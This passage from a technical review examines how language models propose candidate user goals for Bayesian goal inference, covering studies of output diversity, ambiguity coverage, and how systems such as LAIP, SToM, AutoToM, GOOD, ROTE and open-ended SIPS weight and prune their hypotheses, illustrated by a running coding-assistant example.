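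Xu shows that two programs for the same statistical model can get different bounds. Xu tested this on a textbook problem about the effects of coaching at eight schools. The model assumes the true effects follow a bell curve with an unknown mean and spread. A "centred" program draws each school's effect directly from that curve. A "non-centred" program draws a standard random number for each school, multiplies it by the spread and adds the mean. The two programs are mathematically identical, and Xu confirmed this at 200,000 points to within rounding error.

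The bell-shaped fit suits the non-centred program better than the centred one. In the centred version, the possible school effects crowd together as the spread approaches zero, so the unknowns form a funnel shape that a bell curve fits badly. With a simple fit that treats the unknowns as independent, the non-centred program got 6.1 times the weight of the centred one. The published procedure fits the unknowns jointly and averages over several samples, but Xu's reproduction of it still gave a 1.9-fold difference. In a larger problem with 64 groups, the difference was 8.9-fold.

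An error of this size can change a conclusion. With the simple fit, eight of nine rival models ranked above the centred program even after averaging over 2,000 samples, although the data supported all eight less well than the centred program. In the coding example, underestimating C's score by a factor of 6.1 would lower its posterior from .409 to .102. A factor of 1.9 would lower it to .267, behind both A and B.

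Which form a program takes depends largely on the language model. Xu asked six models to write programs for three problems, 20 times each, and classified the 360 results. Among programs that fitted either form, GPT-4o-mini always wrote the centred one and Claude Opus 5 never did, on all three problems. GPT-5.5 wrote each form about half the time, so repeated runs with that model could give different answers from the same data. Xu did not run these programs through the whole procedure, so the counts do not measure how often a final answer is wrong.

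This is a scoring error, and a prior can neither justify nor correct it. Both programs express the same statistical model, so they have the same marginal likelihood on the same data. It may be reasonable to give a high prior to a model that the language model writes often, but that does not change the marginal likelihood. Nor could a prior compensate for the error, because a prior has to be fixed before the data arrive and the error changes with the data. In one set of tests with the simple fit, the non-centred program got 9.2 times the weight of the centred one when measurements were noisy, while the centred program got four times the weight of the non-centred one when they were precise.

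To fix this, Xu rewrites each program in equivalent forms, checks the equivalence numerically and keeps the highest bound. This restored the correct order of all eight rivals, but it works only for models that someone has supplied a suitable rewriting rule for. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) instead replaces the marginal likelihood with stacking, which chooses weights by how well the combined models predict. Xu notes that criteria of this kind avoid the problem. But stacking weights are not posterior probabilities, and one request from one user offers little to predict.

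Goals in plain language can have the same error if a language model rates "delete the tests of retired features" and "clear out obsolete tests" differently on the same evidence. Dividing by Q cannot correct this, even if Q is exact. Keeping the highest rating would not be safe either. Xu can keep the highest bound because every bound is at or below the same true value, but a language model's rating can be too high, and a goal with many wordings would have more chances to be overrated. Averaging the ratings across wordings removes that advantage, but not any error the wordings share.

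## Which goals do language models tend to leave out?

When a system can't compute Q for a particular goal, researchers can still learn about the shape of Q by asking a model the same question many times and counting the different answers. Most of these experiments concern open-ended text, such as metaphors, jokes and recommendations. The ones closest to goal inference check whether a model finds every reading of an ambiguous question. In both kinds of experiment, models often repeat a few typical answers and leave out many valid ones.

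### How often models repeat themselves

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models, using 1,100 prompts that have many acceptable answers. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A small classifier judged this, and agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of test pairs. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Larger models often varied less than smaller ones. For example, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 gave 5.7 different answers, and the 27-billion-parameter version gave 3.0.

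When asked for the best car to get in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers that Zhang and colleagues print. Eight people each named a different car, and none chose the RAV4 Hybrid. Any one person would probably give the same answer every time, so the variety appears only across a population. A goal proposer has to cover that variety because the user could be anyone in that population. The eight people were the researchers themselves, all from one institution, so a broader group would probably have varied more.

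Later models also repeat themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked eight models 40 questions that each have at least 20 correct answers, such as "Name a US state". On average, 100 answers to a question covered only 10 per cent of the correct ones. Claude 4 Sonnet named California 95 times out of 100 and named only one other state.

Drawing more samples may not help much in finding the goals a model leaves out. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should be equally likely, more than 94 per cent of calls produce the same one. On some prompts the favoured option's log-probability (natural log) is more than 14 higher than an alternative's, making it over a million times as probable. Raising the temperature to 2 would halve that gap to 7, but the favoured option would still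 be about 1,100 times as probable, and a system would need about 3,300 draws for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the alternative.

### Do different models leave out the same answers?

Adding a second proposer fills the gaps only if the two models leave out different things. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models, which each gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended queries from real conversations. It measured the similarity between numerical representations of the answers' meanings, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and query, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded .8. Between different models, the average was .71 to .82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

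Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found nearly the same average similarity within models, .805, when 15 newer models wrote metaphors, but they dispute what it means. Jiang and colleagues gave only one reference point, the .1 to .2 typical of answers to unrelated queries. Answers to the same query share a topic and a format, so they score much higher even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically scored about .7, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded .8. Among all pairs of answers to the same query, at least 61 per cent exceeded .8. The models do converge, but less than the original comparison suggests.

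Counting ideas is more informative than measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2 per cent did. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers that the labeller could classify.

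Rarer ideas do appear, but finding them by repeated sampling takes many draws. Only 7 of the 750 answers compared time to a book, so a system sampling from this pool would need about 320 draws for a 95 per cent chance of getting that comparison. Of the 37 comparisons in the pool, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. If goals behave in the same way, a system that asks for one goal at a time may never get some that the model would include in a list.

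None of this shows that models leave out other metaphors for time more often than people do. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might favour it just as strongly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them. Using a second model to propose goals could still be useful, since models differ in some habits, such as the form in which they write statistical models.

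### Training data, preference training and the prompt

When a model rarely suggests a goal, the goal may be rare in the model's training text, later training may have made the suggestion less likely, or the prompt may make other goals more likely. These causes have different remedies.

#### Training data

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, reflects what people write about rather than what they want, but its answers vary much more than the finished model's. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this loss of variety in Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the meanings varied. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

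| Version | Imitating example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 per cent. The original training text therefore explains little of the repetition in this model, although it still influences which answers remain.

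The breadth of the example answers used in training also seems to matter. Think learned from the answers of only two other models. Instruct began as a copy of Think after that stage, then regained some variety by training on examples from more sources. The two versions also had different starting points, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the data.

Some of the lost variety came from mistakes, which a proposer is better off without. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38 per cent of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions.

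Karouzos and colleagues also used prompts about contested values, which are closer to goals. Think lost 78 per cent of its variety on these prompts, yet its answers still contradicted one another. The researchers could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of views or mere inconsistency. Instruct's answers became more uniform in both meaning and position. The measure also shows only how much variety was lost, not which values were lost.

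#### Preference training

*Verbalized Sampling* blames a bias in the human ratings that developers use to train models. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so they may rate a typical answer above an unusual one that is just as good. Suppose a rating equals the answer's real quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training rewards high ratings but also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength λ. If several goals would make equally good answers, the trained model proposes each with probability

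Q(g|e) ∝ Q₀(g|e)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/λ

Here Q₀ is the base model's proposal distribution. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the coding example, suppose that the base model proposes each goal as often as users have it and that α equals λ. Then γ is 2.

| Goal | Base model | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| A: repair the code | .50 | .685 |
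| B: passing build today | .30 | .247 |
| C: delete tests of retired features | .15 | .062 |
| D: find out why tests fail | .05 | .007 |

A fairly mild preference for typical answers is therefore enough to make an accurate proposer much like the one in the example. It raises the number of draws needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing D from 59 to about 440.

A preference for typical answers makes a model propose rare goals even less often, but it cannot by itself make the model propose a rare goal more often than a common one. If the model does propose the rare goal more often, the cause must be the base model, the prompt, or raters who consider some goals better answers than others.

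*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias with 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. Raters considered the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at .57 using one base model and .65 using another. This is good evidence that ratings and typicality go together, but raters may not want typicality itself. They may prefer clear writing, which is also predictable, and two equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

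The Olmo results suggest that this bias is only part of the explanation, since Think lost most of its variety before preference training began. But Think learned from example answers written by models that had already had preference training, and these may have passed the bias on. Preference training may also serve unusual users badly for another reason. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, from 25 people per item, and found that the automatic raters used in training matched people less well where tastes differed.

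#### The wording of the prompt

Models can leave out answers they know. When *Verbalized Sampling* asked for lists of 20 answers instead of single ones, the models gave 64 per cent of the possible correct answers, up from 10 per cent, with the same total number of answers. They therefore knew most of the answers they had left out when asked for one at a time.

A prompt can also supply a hypothesis, which the model then repeats. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100 children aged seven to ten on a puzzle with five coloured boxes and 13 keys. A video taught the children that each key opens the box of the same colour, but this is true only of the red box. The real rule is that the number on the key must match the number of shapes on the box. Even the right key sometimes fails, so one failure does not disprove a rule.

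The prompt gave the language models the false colour rule as a starting hypothesis, and the models wrote their own rules as short programs. On the first trial, they always produced the colour rule, with every version of the prompt. By contrast, 21 of the 100 children tried a key that did not match the box's colour.

The prompt probably explains much of this difference, because it offered the colour rule as a starting point. The comparison is also uneven, since the models had to state a rule while the children only had to pick up a key. A child who chose a different colour may have had another rule in mind, or none. But the models' later proposals were also narrow. The models matched keys to boxes by colour, shape or number, and Qin and colleagues never saw a less obvious rule, such as one requiring an odd number on the key.

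Narrow proposals worked well here because the real rule was simple. GPT-5.2 could find it while considering only one hypothesis at a time, whereas only 15 per cent of the children applied it to new boxes afterwards. DeepSeek V3.2 never found it, even with reliable keys and a full description of the boxes. The system asked for revised rules as evidence came in, so it could replace the incorrect colour rule it started with. A system that proposes hypotheses only once would have kept that rule.

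The puzzle concerns rules about boxes rather than a person's goals. In the coding example, the user's request is the closest equivalent to the supplied rule. A similar effect could explain why the proposer gives so little weight to the list of retired features.

### From open-ended text to goals

None of these experiments asked a model what a user wanted. Applying their results to goals assumes that a model narrows its guesses about a user as much as it narrows its metaphors. Narrowing may be justified for goals, because a request and its context are evidence of what the user wants. If 95 users in 100 want a repair, a proposer that suggests a repair 95 times in 100 is correct. Choosing California 95 times in 100 is clearly too often only because the question gives no reason to prefer one state. Judging a goal proposer therefore requires records of what users turned out to want.

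Applying the results also assumes that a typical answer describes a typical goal, but models can favour what people often write about, or what seems ideal, over what is common. *NoveltyBench* cites earlier studies in which model outputs favoured particular demographic groups and countries. This would bias goal proposals if the groups want different things when they make the same request and the model proposes what the favoured group would want.

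### Settling on one reading of a request

Ambiguous questions provide more direct evidence, because a reading of a question is a hypothesis about what the speaker meant. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, used questions such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. They told each model to look for ambiguity, list every reading and answer each one. One test had 123 ambiguous questions about passages of text, and the other had 131 about databases. Questions in both tests had just over two correct answers on average. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model found every correct answer.

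| Model | Questions about passages | Questions about databases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 45.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 50.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to find every reading | 61.0 | 74.1 |

The prompt asked for every reading, so a request for a single answer does not explain these omissions. Some may occur because a model recognises a reading but writes a faulty database query for it. On unambiguous questions, the standard 235B model wrote a correct query 74 per cent of the time. If faulty queries were its only problem, it should have fully answered about 55 per cent of the questions with two readings and 41 per cent of those with three. It fully answered 18.3 per cent overall. Unless queries for ambiguous questions are much harder to write, the model probably failed to recognise many of the readings.

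The lists also contained many wrong answers. About half of the answers from the standard 235B model matched none of the correct ones, so a longer list is not necessarily more complete. More reasoning did not reliably help either. Saparina and Lapata observed that reasoning models often got stuck on one interpretation of a question about a passage.

Training can make a model cover more of the correct answers or fewer. Reinforcement learning raised coverage for the small model in the last row of the table, which was rewarded for covering all the correct answers to ambiguous questions. Imitating example answers lowered full coverage on the passage questions from 45.5 to 20.3 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of the original training questions had only one answer, and the model learned to give only one even though the researchers repeated the ambiguous examples to balance the data. But on the database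 questions, imitation raised full coverage from 3.8 to 58.8 per cent.

These scores weight all readings of a question equally, but users may mean one far more often than another. If nine users in ten mean that the budget applies to both kinds of film, leaving out that reading loses nine tenths of the posterior and leaving out the other loses only a tenth, but the score is the same.

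## How do published goal-inference systems treat their proposals?

When a language model proposes too narrow a range of goals, a system can limit the harm by merging repeated suggestions, taking its prior from a source other than the model, and adding new goals as evidence arrives. Published systems do some of these, but rarely all three.

Later systems followed two earlier programs. Ellis's program for the number game scored each distinct suggestion once. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with sequential Monte Carlo to infer hidden rules. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of weighted hypotheses and updates it as evidence comes in.

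Five systems from 2025 apply similar ideas to people. LAIP is the system that Gelpí and colleagues tested on the restaurant story. *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Xia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SToM, which tracks what a conversation partner wants. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about what characters in stories and videos believe or want. GOOD, by Ma and colleagues, infers a user's goals from conversation, and its designers revised it in 2026. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, which predicts what someone will do next by writing short programs that could have produced their behaviour so far.

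| System | What the proposer sees | Prior | Divides by Q? | Merges repeats? | Can candidates enter later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAIP | The scene, before any action | Equal, or stated by the language model | No | Prompt asks for mutually exclusive hypotheses | No |
| SToM | The scenario, both backgrounds and the agent's own goal | Set by the language model | No | Not described | Not described |
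| AutoToM | The question and the observed events | Prompt for the initial belief, none for goals | No | Not described | When the search adds a variable or an earlier event |
| GOOD (revised) | Its current goals and the latest dialogue | Not separate from the ranking | No | Not described | After each round of dialogue |
| ROTE | The observed actions | Included in the formula, with short programs preferred | No | Not described | Yes, in place of low-scoring programs |

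None of the five divides by Q, unlike the word-guessing program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Leaving out Q isn't necessarily a mistake, because a system that scores each distinct entry on its list once doesn't need it. For LAIP, SToM and AutoToM, the more important questions are whether the entries are distinct and whether the list includes the right one.

### Candidates fixed before the evidence arrives

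LAIP prompts the language model for 20 hypotheses before the person acts. The actions therefore affect only the likelihoods, and LAIP does not use the same evidence twice. In the main version of the restaurant test, all 20 hypotheses had the same prior. A uniform prior gives a broad preference more weight the more hypotheses the language model happened to write for it.

In a second story from the same work, Carol has to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday and watches what Alice eats on four occasions. One of the 20 hypotheses is that Alice loves comfort food, and another is that she prefers simple home cooking and comfort food classics. If all the hypotheses had equal priors, a taste for comfort food would start at .10 because two hypotheses describe it, while a taste for Thai food would start at .05.

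LAIP still handled the story well. Another language model generated Alice's choices, and she ate food she particularly liked only once. The other times, circumstances such as illness or a lack of restaurants led her to something plainer. LAIP gave a total of .37 to Thai and Indian food, two of her real preferences. A language model that estimated the probabilities directly gave these less than .05, and gave .62 to hypotheses about plain or comfort food.

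The list also included the possibility that Alice's favourite cuisine was something unexpected and unknown. This entry's final probability was .057, close to the .05 it would get from an even split. It left a little probability for missing hypotheses without identifying any of them.

Gelpí and colleagues also tested LAIP on ten routes past the restaurants, using seven language models, and compared the results with an exact calculation. The correlation between the two was .94 when LAIP used GPT-4o and at least .55 when it used any of the other models. Every method in this test received the same hypotheses, so the result supports LAIP's scoring but does not test its proposals. The researchers warn that language models may propose stereotyped hypotheses, and they suggest importance sampling and revised proposals as future work.

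SToM works with a much shorter list. Before the conversation starts, GPT-4o suggests three to five intentions the partner might have and gives each a starting probability. After each remark, GPT-4o estimates how likely the remark would be under each intention, and SToM updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the updated probabilities and writes the replies.

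SToM also calculates how confident it should be. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one candidate has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when K candidates are equally probable. The confidence is

1 − H / ln K

The prompt encourages bold action on the most probable intention when confidence is high and questions when it is low. Dividing by ln K adjusts for the length of the list, but not for intentions missing from it. Suppose the coding assistant has listed only A (repair the code) and B (get a passing build today), and the user has opened three test files from a retired feature. The assistant's confidence would be .94, and it would act boldly on B even though B's correct probability is .003.

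Xia and colleagues tested SToM in SOTOPIA, a set of 90 simulated social situations such as negotiations. The average overall score was 3.13 for the small model alone, 3.45 with SToM, and 3.38 for a version given the partner's true intention. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that tracking uncertainty encourages better behaviour than being given the true intention.

The overall score is a poor measure of how well SToM infers intentions, since the version with perfect knowledge scored lower. That version did better at achieving the agent's own goal, scoring 7.62 against SToM's 7.32. Part of SToM's advantage over the small model alone may also come from its use of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, at every turn.

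### Stopping when uncertainty is low

AutoToM builds a model for each situation. It first selects the hidden quantities that matter, such as what a character has seen, believes or wants. A language model suggests a few possible values for each, then estimates the conditional probabilities that link them, such as the probability of an action given a goal and a belief. If the answer remains too uncertain, AutoToM adds another hidden quantity or takes an earlier event into account.

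The search scores each model by its utility:

U = −H − .02 × (number of hidden variables)

Here H is the entropy of the answer. The search stops once U reaches −.693, or −ln 2. Two equally probable answers have an entropy of ln 2, so the threshold rejects an even split between them.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, which a monkey then damages without her knowledge. She starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM's initial model leaves out Kavya's action and gives a probability of .50 that she believes the roses are fresh. Its utility is −.733, so the search continues. After AutoToM adds her action and goal, the probability rises to .97 and the utility to −.195, and the search stops. Here the uncertainty fell because AutoToM had taken relevant evidence into account.

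Uncertainty can also fall because a candidate is missing. This is an inference from the stopping rule, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. Suppose the coding assistant used the same rule, with the user's goal as its only hidden variable. With all four goals listed, the entropy is 1.27 and the search continues. If the language model had suggested only A and C (delete the tests of retired features), the entropy would be .65 and the utility −.67, which is above the threshold, so the search would stop. C would then have a probability of .643 instead of the correct .409.

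If the language model had suggested only A, the entropy would be zero and A would pass with certainty. A list of two cannot have an entropy above .693, so only the small complexity penalty can keep the search going. An entropy threshold therefore favors short lists, whether or not the evidence has ruled anything out.

Omitting a goal can also raise the entropy. If the user opened one test file from a retired feature, C would be clearly ahead, and the complete list would have an entropy of .61. Leaving C out would raise it to .92. AutoToM would then continue searching, but for more hidden variables or earlier events. If it reused its earlier list of goals, as it can to save computation, C would still be missing.

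#### How the prompts and pruning shape the list

AutoToM's prompts also affect which candidates appear. The belief prompt instructs the language model to ignore how likely the beliefs are, while the goal prompt calls for goals that fit the available information perfectly. A user who opens the list of retired features does not obviously want a repair, so a proposer that followed the goal prompt closely could omit A, even though its correct probability is .227.

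To estimate a likelihood, AutoToM prompts the language model to choose between "likely" and "unlikely". Some of these prompts instruct the model to count anything possible as likely. This could blur the differences the inference needs, because opening the list is possible under all four goals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

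AutoToM then removes candidates that make one of these conditional probabilities very low. If the coding assistant removed every goal with a likelihood below .15, it would remove A despite A's high prior, and C would rise to .529. Pruning did not visibly reduce accuracy in AutoToM's tests, where the average was 80.9 per cent with pruning and 80.2 per cent without it. AutoToM used 53 per cent more tokens when it did not prune.

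Across five benchmarks, AutoToM did considerably better than GPT-4o, the language model it used, which alone answered 63.4 per cent of the questions correctly. AutoToM came close to the 82.7 per cent that the same method reached when researchers specified the hidden variables by hand. But the questions come with possible answers. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, AutoToM's final probabilities refer to those answers, which always include the correct one. The results are good evidence that AutoToM chooses variables and scores hypotheses well, but weak evidence that it would propose the right goal without being given possible answers.

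### Adding and ranking goals during a conversation

GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue) addresses the missing-goal problem more directly. It builds on assistance games, in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the human knows. In the usual version, the human has one fixed goal from a known set. In an open-universe assistance game, the human has a set of goals whose number and content can change, and the robot's reward is the number of current goals it satisfies.

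For example, someone might ask a shopping assistant for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later add that it must be dairy-free. Ma and colleagues consider exact inference intractable in this setting. They offer GOOD as a practical approximation and do not claim that it is optimal or that its estimates converge on the right answer.

The earlier form of GOOD, described in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), stays closer to Bayes' rule. It prompts a language model to role-play a person with a given goal, and uses the probability the model assigns to the user's words as the likelihood. For an additional "unspecified" candidate, the model role-plays a person with no stated goal. If this candidate explains the user's words best, the system requests new goals.

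Before applying Bayes' rule, this version divides each likelihood by the total for the listed goals. Every goal has the same divisor, so this does not change how goals compare within a single round. But the result depends on which other goals are listed. In the coding example, B's likelihood of .20 becomes .15 when all four goals are listed and .67 when A is the only alternative. The result therefore does not measure how well a goal explains the user's words, and a system cannot safely compare results between rounds if the list has changed.

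The revised version works with sets of goals, since a user may want several things at once. After each round of dialogue, a language model proposes new sets, and GOOD removes those that seem unlikely. In one version of the ranking, the language model compares the sets in pairs. The more likely set receives two points for a win and the other receives two points for a loss. If both seem equally likely, each receives one win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each receives one loss. GOOD summarises the results with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. With α wins and β losses, the mean is

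α / (α + β)

GOOD treats a set as likely if its mean is high enough and its variance low enough.

A win rate is not a posterior probability, however. If the language model always picks the goal with the higher correct posterior, C wins all its comparisons and has a mean of 1, although its probability is only .409. B has a mean of .67, A has .33 and D (find out why the tests began to fail) has 0. C would also have a mean of 1 if its posterior were .99. If the model sometimes declared ties, the gaps between the means would narrow, but the means would still reflect the order of the posteriors more than the differences between them.

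Omitting or repeating goals also changes the win rates. If only A and B are listed, B wins its one comparison and has a mean of 1. If all four goals are listed but D appears in three wordings, A's mean rises from .33 to .60 because A now beats three versions of D instead of one. Whether a goal passes a threshold on the mean therefore depends on which other goals the proposer supplied.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions, so a complete list of candidates can be compared with one the language model wrote. They wrote four versions of each of the five options for the complete list. The language model's list had ten candidates and might not include the correct answer.

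| Method | Correct answer on the list | Candidates generated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison in pairs | 100.0% | 33.3% |
| Asking for the most likely candidate | 58.9–63.3% | 32.2–34.4% |
| Asking for a probability for each candidate | 55.6–61.1% | 26.7–33.3% |

Better ranking helped a lot when the correct answer was already on the list, but hardly at all when the model had to generate it. If the comparisons were still perfect on the generated lists, those lists contained the correct answer for only a third of the questions. But the comparisons may have become harder, because generated candidates can be close to the right answer without matching it. The test also used multiple-choice questions instead of user requests, so it does not measure how often GOOD misses a user's goal.

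In full conversations about shopping, household tasks and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that kept no list of goals. It cost slightly more per round. GOOD also scored far higher for interpretability, largely because the test penalised assistants that showed no reasoning about goals.

### Writing hypotheses to fit the behaviour

ROTE's proposer and scorer use the same evidence. A language model reads what someone has done so far and writes Python programs that would behave the same way. One program might carry toys to the bedroom, while another puts them on chairs. ROTE then weights each program by its prior times the probability of the observed actions under that program, and combines the programs' predictions of the next action.

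Each program predicts one action at a time. ROTE gives the predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, to allow for mistakes. If ε is .1 and there are six possible actions, a correct prediction has a probability of .90 and a wrong one .02, a ratio of 45. A program that correctly predicts two more actions than another therefore has a likelihood about 2,000 times higher. Compared with this, a tenfold difference in how likely the language model is to write each program matters little, provided that it writes both.

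Using the evidence twice causes a different problem here. A language model could write a program that lists the observed actions in order, which would fit them perfectly but predict nothing useful. ROTE asks for concise code and appeals to a prior that favours short programs. In its tests, shorter programs did predict better, although the likelihood calculation did not include program length.

ROTE can also use sequential Monte Carlo to replace poorly scoring programs with new ones. This improved early predictions when the initial set of programs was small, but the benefit faded as the set grew. Jha and colleagues conclude that the first suggestions are often varied enough. That may hold for tests in which agents patrolled a grid or moved coloured blocks, since such behaviour has fairly few sensible explanations, but a user's request may have many more.

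In these tests, ROTE predicted people's next actions about as well as other people did, and better than AutoToM. But the researchers ran AutoToM with small open models, whereas its designers had used GPT-4o, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well AutoToM can perform. People were better than ROTE at predicting some goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Predicting actions is also easier than inferring goals, because a program with the wrong goal can still predict the right next step.

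Thought tracing, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), generates hypotheses about what a person may be thinking and weights them by what the person perceives and does. The hypotheses are written in ordinary language instead of code. Jha and colleagues group it with AutoToM among methods that use a language model to enumerate hypotheses.

### When one model proposes and scores

If the same language model proposes goals and scores them, a single misunderstanding can cause errors in both steps. Suppose the coding assistant's model fails to link the list of retired features to deleting tests. It then rarely proposes C, and when scoring, it gives the user's decision to open the list the same likelihood under every goal. Even if a designer added C to the candidate goals by hand, its posterior would stay at its prior of .15 instead of rising to the correct .409.

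The result is worse if the model also supplies the prior and its estimates match how often it proposes each goal. C would then get .09, and the whole posterior would equal Q. The calculation would only reproduce the model's proposal frequencies, though it would look like independent confirmation of the proposals.

A language model can make different errors when it proposes goals than when it scores them. On the restaurant story, GPT-4o judged the likelihood of each action far better than it judged the hypotheses directly. In GOOD's ranking test, the language model recognised correct answers far more reliably than the system found them through generated lists. Asking a model a different question can therefore reveal knowledge that was missing from its proposals. But both tests had clear right answers, and a model may score less reliably when a goal is unusual or depends on specialist knowledge.

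Using different language models to propose and score goals might help, but models often favour the same ideas. A scorer is more independent if it uses other evidence, such as the operator's joystick movements in Fu and colleagues' system.

The same problem can affect the tests. In SToM's evaluation, GPT-4o proposed and scored the partner's intentions, simulated the partner, and graded the conversation. If GPT-4o favors the same intentions when proposing them and when simulating a person, the evaluation will overstate how well SToM infers people's intentions. GOOD's tests also used language models as simulated users and as judges. Ma and colleagues compared the judges with human raters and found correlations of .99 for shopping and .85 for household tasks. These correlations support the grading on those tasks, but they don't show whether real users would have goals that the simulated users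 never expressed.

### Why designers leave the scores uncorrected

The most practical reason is the amount of computation required. AutoToM already makes about 30 language model calls and uses roughly 11,300 tokens per question. Comparing every pair in a list of 20 goals takes 190 comparisons. Estimating Q by sampling the proposer many times could easily take more computation than the scoring it was meant to correct.

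The correction may also make little difference when the list is short. If an assistant has three to five clearly different candidates, it can score each one once, and the designer's effort is better spent removing duplicates and finding missing goals. This argument is weaker for ROTE, which draws many programs and could count near-copies separately, although strong evidence can outweigh that error.

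Good benchmark results give designers another reason to leave the scoring uncorrected. LAIP and AutoToM, which both use uncorrected scoring, correctly answered 67.5 and 62.3 per cent of the goal questions in MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment. Asked directly, GPT-4 scored 34.0 per cent and GPT-4o 32.3 per cent. People scored 74.0 per cent. But MMToM-QA is a multiple-choice test, so it tests how well a system chooses among goals it is given, whereas an assistant facing a real request has to come up with the possible goals first.

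## What do experiments show about missing hypotheses and wrong weights?

In two studies, programs had to come up with the right answer themselves, unlike in the multiple-choice tests. One program guesses the word that someone is spelling with blocks, and the other guesses the function a user has in mind. Both use importance weights.

### Guessing a word from moving blocks

In the Block Words game of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to guess early which word they are building. The word can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. The researchers designed 16 scenarios, each with 145 to 807 possible words. A computer can score every word in sets this small, which gives an exact answer for comparison.

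The proposer is a character n-gram model that learns from word frequencies which letters tend to follow one another. It usually tries to complete the tower the person just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the proposer checks whether the person was moving a block aside to reach one underneath. If neither applies, it completes a random tower.

The whole method, open-ended SIPS (sequential inverse plan search), keeps a list of at most N words. After each action it does the following:

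1. It proposes N new words, based on the latest action and the current towers.
2. For each new word, it works out how someone spelling that word would have planned at every step so far, and how probable the observed actions would then be.
3. It gives each new word an importance weight based on this likelihood.
4. It multiplies the weight of each word already on the list by the probability of the latest action under that word.
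5. It draws N words from the combined list in proportion to their weights, then merges identical words and adds up their weights.

The proposer picks a tower and then a word, so the program divides by the word's probability given that tower. This gives the right weight on average.

Suppose someone places "i" on a tower that reads "nk". The proposer may suggest "pink", which fits the action. If the person then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes much less likely, because someone spelling "pink" would have to take the "t" off. A proposer on its own would keep suggesting "pink", since the tower still reads "ink".

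In the same study, 100 people each watched eight of the scenarios and could add or remove guesses as they went. Their guesses overlapped more with those of open-ended SIPS (.33 to .36, where 1 means identical) than with those of exact inference (.31) or the proposals alone (.30 to .32). The overlap between two random halves of the human group was .44.

The table shows the average probability each method gave to the right word. The ranges cover lists of 2 to 50 words. The slower planner uses a more sophisticated search and updates its plan after every action instead of every second action.

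| Method | Probability of the right word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals alone | .139–.147 | .003 or less |
| Open-ended SIPS, faster planner | .171–.178 | 0.08–0.95 |
| Open-ended SIPS, slower planner | .186–.204 | 0.32–4.73 |
| Exact inference, faster planner | .153 | 7.31 |
| Exact inference, slower planner | .186 | 37.95 |

#### How a short list can beat exact inference

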